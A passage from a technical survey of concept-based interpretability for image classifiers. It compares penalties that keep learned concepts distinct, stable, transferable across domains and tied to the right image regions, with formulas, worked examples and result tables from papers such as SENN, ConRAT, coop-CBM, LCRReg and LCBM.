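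In a test on the synthetic shapes, twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches closest to each discovered concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Eight students judged each method. With the paper's method, all eight named the five shapes that determine the labels. Students named an average of 3.9 of the five with principal component analysis, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE, which clusters pieces of images.

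The other methods made different kinds of errors. Two of ACE's five concepts showed the same shape, which a distinctness penalty is meant to prevent. Principal components are perpendicular by construction, yet one of them had two shapes in all ten of its closest patches, so making concepts perpendicular does not ensure that each represents one thing. It is unclear how much the distinctness term, R, contributed to the perfect score, because the only ablation removed the completeness objective and kept R.

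On Animals with Attributes, the penalty did not prevent near-duplicate concepts, even though both penalty strengths were 10, 100 times their value on the synthetic shapes. Yeh and colleagues searched for 70 concepts, then deleted one of any two whose inner product exceeded 0.95, which left 53.

The formula helps explain why two concepts can end up nearly identical. With 70 concepts, one pair of near-copies adds only 2 × 0.95/(70 × 69) = 0.0004 to the second average, while each concept's closeness to its own patches has a weight of 1/70 in the first. If the two averages have equal strengths, turning one copy to a right angle from the other improves R only if that copy loses less than about 0.03 of its average closeness to its patches. If many patches show grass, two concepts can therefore both represent grass with almost no effect on R.

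### Shared words in a text

Concepts in a document can overlap in a more literal sense. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, introduced ConRAT, a classifier that explains the sentiment of a review through K excerpts of ℓ consecutive words each. Each excerpt is one concept. Row k of a matrix M has a 1 for every word in excerpt k and a 0 for every other word, and the overlap loss is

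L_overlap = ‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖².

Each off-diagonal entry of MMᵀ is the number of words that two excerpts share. The diagonal entries equal ℓ, so subtracting ℓI sets them to zero. If two ten-word excerpts share four words, they add 2 × 4² = 32 to the loss.

Two separate excerpts can still be about the same thing, such as a beer's foam. A second loss, the diversity loss, discourages this by penalising the mean cosine similarity between the vectors that represent the excerpts.

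Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on 50,000 beer reviews with only the overall rating as a label. They compared its excerpts with sentences that people had marked as describing the beer's appearance, aroma, palate, taste or overall quality. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the model's selected words that people had marked and the share of marked words that the model selected.

| ConRAT with five ten-word concepts | Task accuracy | F1 against human annotations |
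|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 89.64 | 26.90 |
| Without the overlap loss | 91.05 | 18.37 |
| Without the diversity loss | 90.85 | 16.95 |

Each loss lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point and raises the F1 score by 8.5 to 10 points. This trade-off is clearer than in BotCL or ECO-Concept, where the distinctness penalties hardly changed accuracy. Antognini and Faltings attribute the higher accuracy without the losses to spurious correlations with the label, but they did not test this. A classifier may also benefit from having several excerpts cover the most informative passage.

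The overlap loss can also keep only a limited number of concepts separate, but the limit depends on the number of words in the text instead of the number of dimensions. The beer reviews average 184 words, so in a review of that length, some of twenty twenty-word excerpts must overlap. In another experiment, ConRAT learned a larger set of twenty-word concepts and kept the five that overlapped least with the rest. The F1 score was lower when the larger set had twenty concepts (32.8) than when it had ten (44.9).

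### One filter for each phrase

The concept uniqueness loss of Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, sounds like another distinctness penalty, but it works by supervision. Their network has a layer with one filter for each phrase from written descriptions of the images. For CUB there are 398 phrases, such as "red leg" and "green head". If zₖ is 1 when phrase k appears in an image's description and 0 otherwise, and yₖ is the filter's activation after a sigmoid, then the loss is

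L_u = −Σₖ [zₖ log yₖ + (1 − zₖ) log(1 − yₖ)].

The cross-entropy on phrase labels does not compare filters with each other, so two filters become different only if their phrases appear with different images. If two phrases always appeared together, two identical filters would give the lowest loss. Something close to this happened on CUB, where most training images with a "red leg" also have a "white patch", and the filter for "red leg" responded to white patches.

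To keep concepts distinct, Wickramanayake and colleagues used a mapping consistency loss, which places filter outputs and phrases in a common space. A filter's output must lie closer to its own phrase than to any other phrase. Its output for an image that contains the concept must also lie closer to that phrase than its output for an image that lacks the concept.

| Losses on CUB | Task accuracy | Filters matched to the right phrase |
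|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 73.3 | – |
| With concept uniqueness | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| With mapping consistency | 74.9 | 61.9 |
| With both | 80.1 | 84.1 |

Accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points with both losses. This is much more than any penalty on cosines has achieved, but the network also received written descriptions, which the plain classifier lacked. The result is evidence that concept labels are useful, but it shows little about separating concepts without them.

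### The concept orthogonal loss

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, introduce coop-CBM, an annotated concept bottleneck model with an extra output that predicts the label directly from the features used to predict the concepts. The final label still comes from the concepts alone, so a user can correct the concepts as before. They also add the concept orthogonal loss, which applies to the last layer before the concept predictions.

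Let qᵢ be the feature vector of image i in that layer. The loss uses two quantities:

- d₁, the cosine between qᵢ and qⱼ over all pairs of images in the mini-batch and all concepts on which the two images agree,
- d₂, the same cosine over all pairs and concepts on which the images differ.

The loss is (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|. The first term draws together the representations of images that agree on a concept, and the second moves the representations of images that differ on it towards being at right angles to each other. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou write d₁ and d₂ as sums, but their aim of moving d₁ to 1 and d₂ to 0 makes sense only if both are averages.

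Despite its name, the loss compares the feature vectors of different images, not the vectors of different concepts. It resembles BotCL's contrastive loss but uses attributes instead of classes. Because each image has only one feature vector for all its concepts, the loss terms often conflict. A yellow-headed blackbird and a yellow warbler both have a yellow head, but only the blackbird has a black body, so the "yellow head" term pulls their vectors together while the "black body" term pushes them apart. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou acknowledge this conflict and suggest that, as a result, the layer learns many features for combinations of concepts, from which the next layer can assemble each concept. In support, they observed that most activations in this layer were close to zero.

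The loss was tested on CUB with all 312 attributes, on Animals with Attributes 2, and on TIL, a set of tissue images from 13 tumour types with 185 concepts drawn from medical records.

| Task accuracy | CUB | Animals with Attributes 2 | TIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.3 | 96.2 | 51.1 |
| Jointly trained bottleneck | 80.1 | 95.4 | 49.6 |
| Coop-CBM | 83.6 | 96.6 | 53.4 |
| Coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss | 84.1 | 97.0 | 54.2 |

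Most of the improvement comes from the extra label output rather than the distinctness penalty, the orthogonal loss, which adds 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. On TIL, its gain is no larger than the reported spread of 0.8 to 0.9. The orthogonal loss also adds little when the test images differ from the training images. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou gave the birds coloured backgrounds that matched the species in 80% of training images but only 30% of test images. Accuracy was 35.4% for coop-CBM and 36.2% with the orthogonal loss, with a spread of more than two points.

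The loss has a larger effect on concept accuracy, which rose on CUB from 93.9% to 97.3% for coop-CBM and from 93.2% to 96.4% for the jointly trained bottleneck. When the concept step was trained separately, it rose only from 96.6% to 97.2%. The loss thus closes most of the gap in concept accuracy between joint and separate training. With annotations for only a random tenth of the concepts, coop-CBM's concept accuracy rose from 92.5% to 96.6%. These figures are not comparable with the 96.9% that Koh and colleagues reported, which covers only 112 attributes.

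It is less certain that the between-concept term is responsible. In the main experiments λ was 0.05, which gave this term a twentieth of the weight of the other. Raising λ to 10 lowered task accuracy on CUB only from 84.1% to 83.6%. No experiment measured concept accuracy with either term removed. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou report that the activations contained less information about other concepts, with an impurity score of 0.14 compared with 0.19 for the jointly trained bottleneck. But the two models differ in both the extra output and the orthogonal loss.

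### When real concepts are correlated

Wings and feathers usually appear together, so a penalty that separates the two concepts might distort both. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) argues that related concepts should have similar vectors. For example, "yellow head" should be closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail".

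One study showed the benefit of giving similar vectors to concepts that often occur together. It represented each concept by the list of training images that have it. When an expert corrects some of a model's concepts, the study's system fills in each remaining concept with the average value of its most similar corrected ones. On CUB, this improved task accuracy when the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts. Concept vectors taken from trained networks lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Perpendicular unit vectors would not work for this purpose, because every pair is √2 apart and no concept has a nearest neighbour.

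This is good evidence that knowing which concepts occur together is useful. But Raman and colleagues' best vectors came straight from the annotations, so the network's own vectors need not store the relationships. Concepts with perpendicular vectors can also have correlated activations, even perfectly correlated ones. If "wings" and "feathers" have perpendicular vectors w and f, a photograph of a bird can have the feature vector w + f and activate both, while a photograph of a car activates neither.

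The objection is stronger against methods that act on the activations themselves, such as concept whitening, which makes the activations of different concepts uncorrelated. It also applies to BotCL's penalty on attended features, because wings and feathers occupy the same patches.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tried to answer the objection by duplicating between 10% and 100% of the annotated concepts, as an extreme case of correlation. Task accuracy on CUB stayed between 83.2% and 83.9%. But their loss compares images, not concepts. Duplicating every concept counts each agreement and each difference twice, which leaves both averages unchanged. The test therefore could not have revealed the predicted harm.

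*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) tests an orthogonality penalty on concept activation vectors, which are directions that point from the average features of images without a concept to the average features of images with it. Correlations between concepts in the data tilt these directions. Suppose a network represents neckties and beards by perpendicular unit vectors t and b, and beards appear in 60% of the images with neckties but only 20% of those without. The computed direction for "necktie" is then t + 0.4b. The similarity between the two concepts comes from the sample of photographs, and an orthogonality penalty can correct it.

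Researchers added a squared-cosine penalty to the search for 40 concept directions in networks trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. To check that each direction still detected its concept, they used the AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. With penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 1, the directions became perpendicular and the average AUROC rose slightly. Much larger strengths made it fall sharply. The effect also varied by concept, as separating the directions made "pale skin" easier to detect but "young" harder.

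Erogullari and colleagues saw the benefit when they used the directions to edit a network. They put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair learned to rely on it. They also added a white box that often accompanied the timestamp. Removing the timestamp direction found without the orthogonality penalty lowered accuracy on clean photographs, because it removed related concepts too. With the penalty, the edited classifier performed well on both clean and timestamped photographs. The experiments didn't train the network itself with the penalty, so they don't show how doing so would affect the features it learns.

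*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) also gives a theoretical argument for perpendicular concepts, even if the concepts are correlated in the training data. It considers a linear classifier trained on only some combinations of concepts. The classifier must predict every combination correctly, and must give the same probabilities whichever suitable subset of combinations it was trained on. For yes-or-no concepts and standard training, the paper proves that the features must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that the directions in which different concepts vary must be perpendicular.

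When the directions for two concepts overlap, a classifier for one concept can miss it in images that lack the other. Suppose the directions for "yellow head" and "black body" have length one and a cosine of 0.6, and the training images show a Brewer's blackbird (black body only), a yellow-headed blackbird (both features) and a bird with neither. With long training, a linear classifier for "yellow head" converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which here is perpendicular to the yellow-head direction. The three birds score 0.6, 1.6 and 0 along that direction, so the threshold is 1.1, halfway between 0.6 and 1.6. A yellow warbler, which has the yellow head without the black body, scores 1, so the classifier misses it. If the two directions are perpendicular, the training scores are 0, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.5, and the classifier recognises the warbler, which still scores 1.

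Uselis and colleagues found that features in three families of image models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, partly fit this description. Models that fit it better were also more accurate on unseen combinations. But the theorem covers only linear classifiers, and a more powerful decoder can make right angles unnecessary. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) cites recent work on compressed sensing in which concepts with overlapping directions do not seriously interfere. Compressed sensing recovers a few active components from a compressed signal.

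The theorem also assumes that every combination of concepts can occur. This is reasonable for wings and feathers, since bats have wings without feathers. The assumption fails when one concept implies or excludes another. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a network with built-in relations between concepts. On a set of clothing images, its internal variables for "goods" were strongly correlated with those for "accessories" and "shoes", as expected for a category and its members.

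Some concepts, such as the colours red, green and blue, are mutually exclusive. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) averaged CLIP's features over images of objects in these three colours and three shapes. The colour vectors were roughly perpendicular to the shape vectors but not to one another. This is partly a result of the arithmetic. Once the overall average is subtracted, the vectors for three equally common colours must sum to zero, so if they have equal length they lie 120 degrees apart. This arrangement gives the lowest possible mean cosine, but a squared-cosine penalty would distort it by pushing the vectors towards being perpendicular.

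A penalty can account for such differences by treating pairs of concepts differently. Erogullari and colleagues give chosen pairs a higher or lower weight in the orthogonality penalty. Stein and colleagues search for a small subspace in which the images form clear clusters, and take those clusters as concepts. They then remove that subspace from the features and repeat the search. Concepts from different subspaces are therefore perpendicular, while those within one subspace can be at any angle to each other.

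One study tested whether the scores for two concepts, such as "white" and "small", predict their combination. On coloured shapes, its method had a perfect average precision of 1.000, compared with 0.981 for principal component analysis, which makes all directions perpendicular to one another. On a subset of CUB with three colours and three sizes of bird, the method scored 0.648, slightly below principal component analysis at 0.663. Concepts computed from the annotations scored 0.808, so both methods fell well short of recovering the labelled colours and sizes.

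## How is a concept kept the same across examples and datasets?

Two concepts can be distinct and still change meaning from one image to the next. To keep one meaning, a concept such as "yellow head" must be stable, consistent and generalisable. Stability means that a little noise in a photograph shouldn't change the concept activations or the explanation built on them. Consistency means that the concept should respond to the head in every photograph in a dataset, which BotCL's consistency loss encourages. Generalisability means that the concept should also keep its meaning on data from another source, such as paintings of birds or photographs from another camera.

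A concept can meet the first two demands and fail the third. If every yellow-headed blackbird in the training set appears in a marsh, a concept that responds to the marsh may resist noise and behave the same way in every training photograph, but it stops working when the bird is photographed in a garden.

### Stability and the gradient penalty

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression, which is easy to read because each input has a fixed weight. Their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, replaces the inputs with concept activations h(x) and computes new weights θ(x) for each input:

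f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x).

If "yellow head" has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, it adds 2 to the score. But if the weights are unconstrained, the network could set every activation to 1 and let the weights θ(x) determine the whole decision, which would make the explanation meaningless. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want the weights to change slowly relative to the activations h(x). Near any input x₀, there should be a constant L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

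This condition is hard to enforce directly, so they derive a substitute from the chain rule. If θ were constant, f would depend on x only through h, and its gradient would be θᵀJ, where the Jacobian J contains the derivative of each concept activation with respect to each input value. The penalty measures how far the network departs from this:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖.

By the product rule, the gradient of f is Σθᵢ∇hᵢ + Σhᵢ∇θᵢ. The first sum is θᵀJ, so the penalty is the norm of the second, ‖Σhᵢ∇θᵢ‖. For example, suppose there is one input x and one concept, with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x, so that f(x) = x². At x = 3, the explanation gives a weight of 3 but the score rises at a rate of 6, so the penalty is the difference, 3.

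As written, the penalty has two gaps. First, it restricts the weights but not the activations, so a concept that switches on and off with slight noise is not penalised as long as θ stays constant. Second, changes in the weights can cancel out. If two concepts both have an activation of 1, one weight can rise as fast as the other falls and the penalty remains zero.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose three properties that concepts should have. Fidelity means that the concept activations preserve the relevant information in the input, so they train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the activations. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts can describe each input, which they encourage with a sparsity penalty. Grounding means that a person can immediately understand each concept. They address this by showing the training examples with the highest activations for each concept,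 so grounding is not part of the loss.

On MNIST, the penalty lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, from 99.11% at λ = 0 to 98.7% at λ = 1, the largest value tested. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores, and on a breast-cancer dataset, the penalty often raised accuracy, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute to its regularising effect. On both datasets, however, h(x) = x, so the concepts are the input features. The gains suggest that smoother weights can reduce overfitting, but they don't show how the penalty affects accuracy when concepts are learned. SENN's higher accuracy than logistic regression on COMPAS (82.02% against 78.54%) can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the two models also differ in capacity.

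*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) found a similar pattern in a SENN trained to connect phones to base stations. With λ = 0.001, the SENN's average return was 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network. Larger values of λ lowered the return, but the explanations formed clearer clusters. This SENN also used the raw inputs as its concepts.

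With learned concepts and large images, the Jacobian becomes a practical obstacle, because it needs a derivative for every pair of concept and pixel. Sinha and colleagues computed the penalty only at every tenth training step when they ran SENN with a ResNet. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, could not run the original SENN on driving photographs at all. They take the derivatives with respect to an intermediate layer instead of the pixels, and add two contrastive losses. One of these pulls together the activations of images with the same label. The other compares each image with a copy in which noise replaces everything outside the detected objects:

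L_BT = Σⱼ(1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λΣⱼ≠ₖRⱼₖ².

Rⱼₖ is the cosine similarity between concept j's activations on the original images and concept k's activations on the masked copies. The first sum penalises a concept whose activation changes when the background is removed, so it constrains the activations that SENN's penalty leaves unconstrained. The second sum discourages different concepts from having similar activations.

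C-SENN predicted four driving actions with an average F1 score of 0.618, compared with 0.539 for an earlier version without the contrastive losses and 0.610 for a concept bottleneck model trained on 21 annotated concepts. But C-SENN's concepts correlated little with those annotations. One responded to the right-hand side of each object, for example. Sawada and Nakamura see this mismatch as a possible source of new insights, but it also shows that a concept can be stable without being one that people would name.

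### From one domain to another

Sinha and colleagues found that SENN's concepts often differed between images of the same class and transferred poorly to new domains. In their own network, they dropped the gradient penalty and added three other terms to the loss. They trained it on many labelled images from a source domain, such as photographs, and a few from a target domain, such as sketches.

An encoder F computes the concept activations, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. As in SENN, a second network H computes a relevance score for each concept. Two small networks then predict the label:

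ŷ = ω₁A(F(x) ⊙ H(x)) + ω₂T(F(x)),

where ⊙ multiplies each activation by its relevance. T is the salient concept selection network. Despite its name, nothing in the formula makes it choose a subset of concepts. It rewards activations that predict the label without the relevance scores, so H cannot do all the work.

Contrastive concept learning adds a stability demand. For each image, it compares the activation vector e with the vector e⁺ of an altered copy and the vectors e⁻ of altered copies of other images:

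L_ssl = −log[exp(s(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(e, e⁻)/τ)].

Here s is a similarity measure, and τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The idea is that concepts that stay the same when an image is strongly altered should also stay the same when the domain changes.

Prototype-based grounding directly encourages images of the same class to have similar activations in both domains. For each class, the method averages the activation vectors of five source images and combines the result with the vector of one target image, using a weight μ to set the source domain's share. The combined vector is the class's prototype, and it changes as the encoder learns. The grounding loss is the squared distance between an image's activations and the prototype of its class, so a sketch of an alarm clock should have nearly the same activations as a photograph of one.

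The last term, the fidelity penalty, compares pairs of images from the same class and domain. Sinha and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean consistency within a class, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it to mean the preservation of information. The formula printed by Sinha and colleagues adds the similarity of the two activation vectors to the loss. Minimising that loss would push the vectors apart, so the term must act as a distance. The grounding and fidelity penalties each have a weight of 0.1 relative to the contrastive loss.

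The table shows accuracy on the target domain, averaged over all the pairs of domains tested. The digits are handwritten or from house numbers, VisDA contains renderings and photographs of vehicles, and the other two datasets contain images of objects in several styles, such as photographs and clip art.

| Network | Digits | VisDA | DomainNet | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.3 | 64.6 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
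| SENN | 48.7 | 64.4 | 58.3 | 65.6 |
| BotCL | 31.7 | 65.0 | 58.4 | 64.9 |
| New network without the added losses | 48.7 | 64.4 | 58.3 | 66.1 |
| With grounding | 57.3 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 65.6 |
| With grounding and contrastive learning | 58.3 | 67.9 | 60.7 | 67.3 |

The full system is more accurate than an ordinary network on every dataset, by 0.7 to 6 percentage points. Grounding provides most of the gain on digits, but on Office-Home it lowers accuracy in seven of the 12 pairs when used without contrastive learning. The smaller differences may be unreliable, because the ordinary network, SENN and the new network without the added losses have exactly the same accuracy in nine of the Office-Home pairs, which is rare for separately trained networks.

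Sinha and colleagues measure consistency by comparing the concepts active in two images of the same class. They divide the number of concepts active in both images by the number active in either. If one clock activates "round", "hands" and "red" and another activates "round", "hands" and "wooden", the score is 2/4 = 0.5. On Office-Home, the average score was 0.29 for SENN, 0.66 for BotCL and 0.51 for the new network without the added losses. The new network's score rose to 0.65 with grounding and 0.67 with both grounding and contrastive learning. Grounding improved consistency even where it lowered accuracy. Contrastive learning hardly changed consistency, though it did improve accuracy.

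A high fidelity score doesn't show that the concepts are useful, because a network that activated the same concepts for every image would score a perfect 1. With MNIST as the target, BotCL scored 0.93 but classified only 17% of the digits correctly when the source was USPS, and 38% when it was SVHN. SENN scored lower, at 0.81, but classified 73% and 92% correctly.

Comparing images by class also allows another shortcut. These experiments use as many concepts as classes, so a network could satisfy both the grounding and the fidelity losses perfectly by giving each class its own concept, which would then be only another name for the label. BotCL's consistency loss is less prone to this because it compares the features that one concept attends to, regardless of class. The example images provide some evidence that this did not happen, since one Office-Home concept responded to round faces on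 both alarm clocks and rotary telephones.

### Steering towards known concepts

Medical researchers often know which signs a network should use. For example, microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, are an early sign of the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) introduces LCRReg, a penalty that steers a network towards such signs without concept labels on the main training images.

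The method first builds a small bank of example images. It pastes patches with microaneurysms onto pictures of healthy retinas, and makes a matching set by pasting healthy tissue instead. Both sets contain pasted patches, so they differ mainly in the concept. The network processes the two sets, and the method finds a direction in one of its layers that separates them, for instance with a linear classifier. If a is the layer's output for a training image and Πa is its projection onto the space spanned by the concept directions, the loss is

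L = 1 − cos(a, Πa) = 1 − ‖Πa‖/‖a‖.

If the only concept direction is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a loss of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The outputs (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have a loss of zero. The penalty therefore discourages the layer from encoding anything other than the concept, but doesn't specify whether an image contains it.

Corbetta and colleagues tested this by adding visual markers to the training images that perfectly matched the diagnosis. They then tested the networks on images with the markers swapped between healthy and diseased cases, and on images without markers. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

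| Network | Swapped markers, no penalty | Swapped markers, LCRReg | No markers, no penalty | No markers, LCRReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.8 | 31.5 | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| ResNet152 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 43.7 | 65.7 | 88.9 | 85.3 |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0 | 49.1 | 79.7 | 66.3 |

LCRReg reduced all four networks' reliance on the markers, but only DenseNet121 did better than guessing when the markers were swapped. On images without markers, three of the four networks became less accurate, with InceptionV3 losing 13 points. Corbetta and colleagues note that the improvements for individual networks were not statistically significant.

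The benefit was smaller for retinal images from new collections. A ResNet50 was trained on one collection, APTOS, and tested on five others. LCRReg raised average balanced accuracy on the five from 57.2% to 58.3%, but accuracy on APTOS fell from 96.8% to 94.7%. A post-hoc concept bottleneck, which projects a trained network's features onto concept directions and then fits a correction for what they miss, did better than LCRReg, with 59.8% on the new collections and 96.4% on APTOS. Combining the two methods gave 61.2% on the new collections. All of the accuracies on the new collections are much closer to chance than to the accuracy on APTOS.

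Other experiments tested how to keep the concept direction reliable. When each example image contained lesions from only one source image, the classifier was almost useless on lesions from other images. Using five sources helped, and ten helped more. Although the network changes during training, computing the direction once at the start worked best, and frequent recomputation made training unstable.

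### What invariance can remove

LCRReg makes a layer more uniform across datasets by removing information, some of which may be useful. For example, a layer that represents only microaneurysms cannot be used to detect other signs of disease. Sinha and colleagues' appendix shows the same trade-off in a test of the grounding strength. The figures are averages over the 12 Office-Home pairs, all with contrastive learning.

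| Grounding strength | Distance of target images from the prototypes | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 66.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 67.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 64.6 |

At a strength of 1, the target images almost coincide with their class prototypes, yet accuracy is lower than with no grounding at all.

Matching the domains more closely can do harm. A constant activation is perfectly invariant and useless, but this is easy to detect because accuracy also collapses on the source domain. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a theoretical example where the harm does not show in source accuracy. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and have label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and have label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct in both domains.

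Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 spreads both domains evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly. But their labels are opposite at every point, with the upper half labelled 1 in the source and 0 in the target. Any classifier of the shifted inputs is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at each point. Its two error rates always sum to 1, so reducing its error on the source increases its error on the target by the same amount.

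Another problem arises when classes have different frequencies in the two domains. Suppose half of the source images show blackbirds but only a tenth of the target images do. If the activations have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier predicts "blackbird" for the same share q of images in each. Its error is at least |q − 0.5| in the source and |q − 0.1| in the target, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (2019) also proves that perfect invariance rules out the best possible accuracy when class and domain are statistically dependent and the labels contain no errors.

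These results concern the distribution of activations, not the meaning of a concept. "Yellow head" can mean the same thing in two collections even if yellow heads are rarer in one, and a penalty that forces equal frequencies would distort the concept. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this problem for annotated concept bottleneck models in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The accuracy of these models on CUB falls from about 80% to 66% when backgrounds change. Their method trains one network to predict the domain from the concept vectors and trains the concept encoder to make that prediction fail. It does not penalise small differences below a threshold, so brown can be the main colour of 19% of the birds in one domain and 17% in the other. They report that this relaxed matching gives higher target accuracy than exact matching.

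Some concepts also transfer better than others. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a model moved from plain objects to textured ones. After fine-tuning, it recognised size with 98.5% accuracy and shape with 91%, but colour with only 22%. Discarding colour would make the model's concepts more invariant, but would hurt its accuracy on every task that depends on colour.

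Invariance across the training domains does not guarantee a good concept either. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) points out that the patterns those domains share often mix real content with spurious correlations. If the blackbirds stand in marshes in both the photographs and the paintings, a detector that responds to marshes instead of birds will also be invariant.

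### Separating presence from detail

A possible compromise is to keep a simple signal for whether a concept is present and store its details separately. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) does this with LCBM, a network that discovers its concepts without annotations. For each concept, LCBM computes an embedding of 128 numbers and compares it with a learned prototype to get the probability that the concept is present. It then draws a 0 or a 1 from that probability. "Vehicle" can therefore be marked as present or absent, while the embedding holds the vehicle's colour and size.

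De Santis and colleagues set three criteria for the concepts and assign each a term in the training objective. Representativity means the concepts capture the main features of the image, and its term rewards accurate reconstruction. Completeness means they support the task, and its term rewards correct labels. Alignment means they correspond to things people understand, and its term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the concept probabilities and a fixed prior, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. With a prior of 0.2, each concept should be present in about a fifth of the images.

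The penalty applies to a concept's average probability over a mini-batch. If the network gives the concept a probability of 1 in two images out of ten and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.2 and the penalty is zero. If the penalty were applied to each image separately, it would average 0.50 and would fall to zero only if every probability were 0.2, which would push the network away from confident predictions.

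The alignment term, despite its name, contains no information about human concepts, so any feature that appears in a fifth of the images satisfies it. De Santis and colleagues therefore measured alignment separately, by pairing the discovered concepts with annotated ones and computing an F1 score.

| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy | CUB concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
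| Ordinary network | 59.5 | 57.6 | 68.0 | – |
| SENN | 43.5 | 38.2 | 44.8 | 0.41 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 33.7 | 33.6 | 51.1 | 0.37 |
| LCBM | 57.9 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 0.55 |

Of the three concept models, LCBM is the most accurate and best matches the annotations. De Santis and colleagues write that its accuracy is always within 1–2% of the ordinary network's, but the gap on CUB is 7.4 points. With a larger vision transformer as the backbone, that gap shrinks to 0.6 points.

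Much of LCBM's accuracy appears to come from its embeddings, since accuracy rose with embedding size until it levelled off. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, gained at most 0.4 points from using ten numbers per concept instead of one. They had as many concepts as classes, whereas LCBM used 30 concepts to separate the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, so each concept had to carry more information.

The extra detail makes LCBM's explanations less uniform. The model computes a concept's weight for each class from the concept's embedding, so the same concept can count towards a class in one image and against it in another. Unlike SENN, LCBM has no penalty on how quickly these weights change. In a study with 72 participants, people were still better at finding the image that didn't belong to a concept with LCBM than with BotCL, by up to 25 percentage points. The study used the images that activated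 each concept most strongly, where consistency should be highest. The "generalization" in the paper's title refers to new images from the same dataset, so generalisation to other datasets remains untested.

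## How is a concept tied to particular parts of the input?

A network can predict "red beak" correctly without using the beak. If most red-beaked birds in the training photographs stand on a beach, the network can rely on the sand, or on anything else that reveals the species. Concept accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the predictions are right. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the activation is changing a number that depends on the sand. Input-alignment penalties are meant to prevent this.

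### Concepts that respond to the wrong place

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined bird classifiers like those built by Koh and colleagues, using saliency maps, which mark each pixel by how strongly it influences an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods they tried. Training the concept step separately from the label step did not help. The evidence consists of example images, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not work well for concept models.

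A single map can also look right by accident. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) shows a sparrow for which the concepts "brown upper parts", "striped breast" and "short bill" have similar maps. A reader who saw only one of the three might conclude that the network had used the correct part.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of a concept's positive saliency that falls inside the region annotated for that concept. The table gives the results for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, in per cent, for three ways of computing the saliency map.

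| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 95 | 28 | 65 | 22 |
| PartImageNet | 99 | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| Pascal-Part | 96 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

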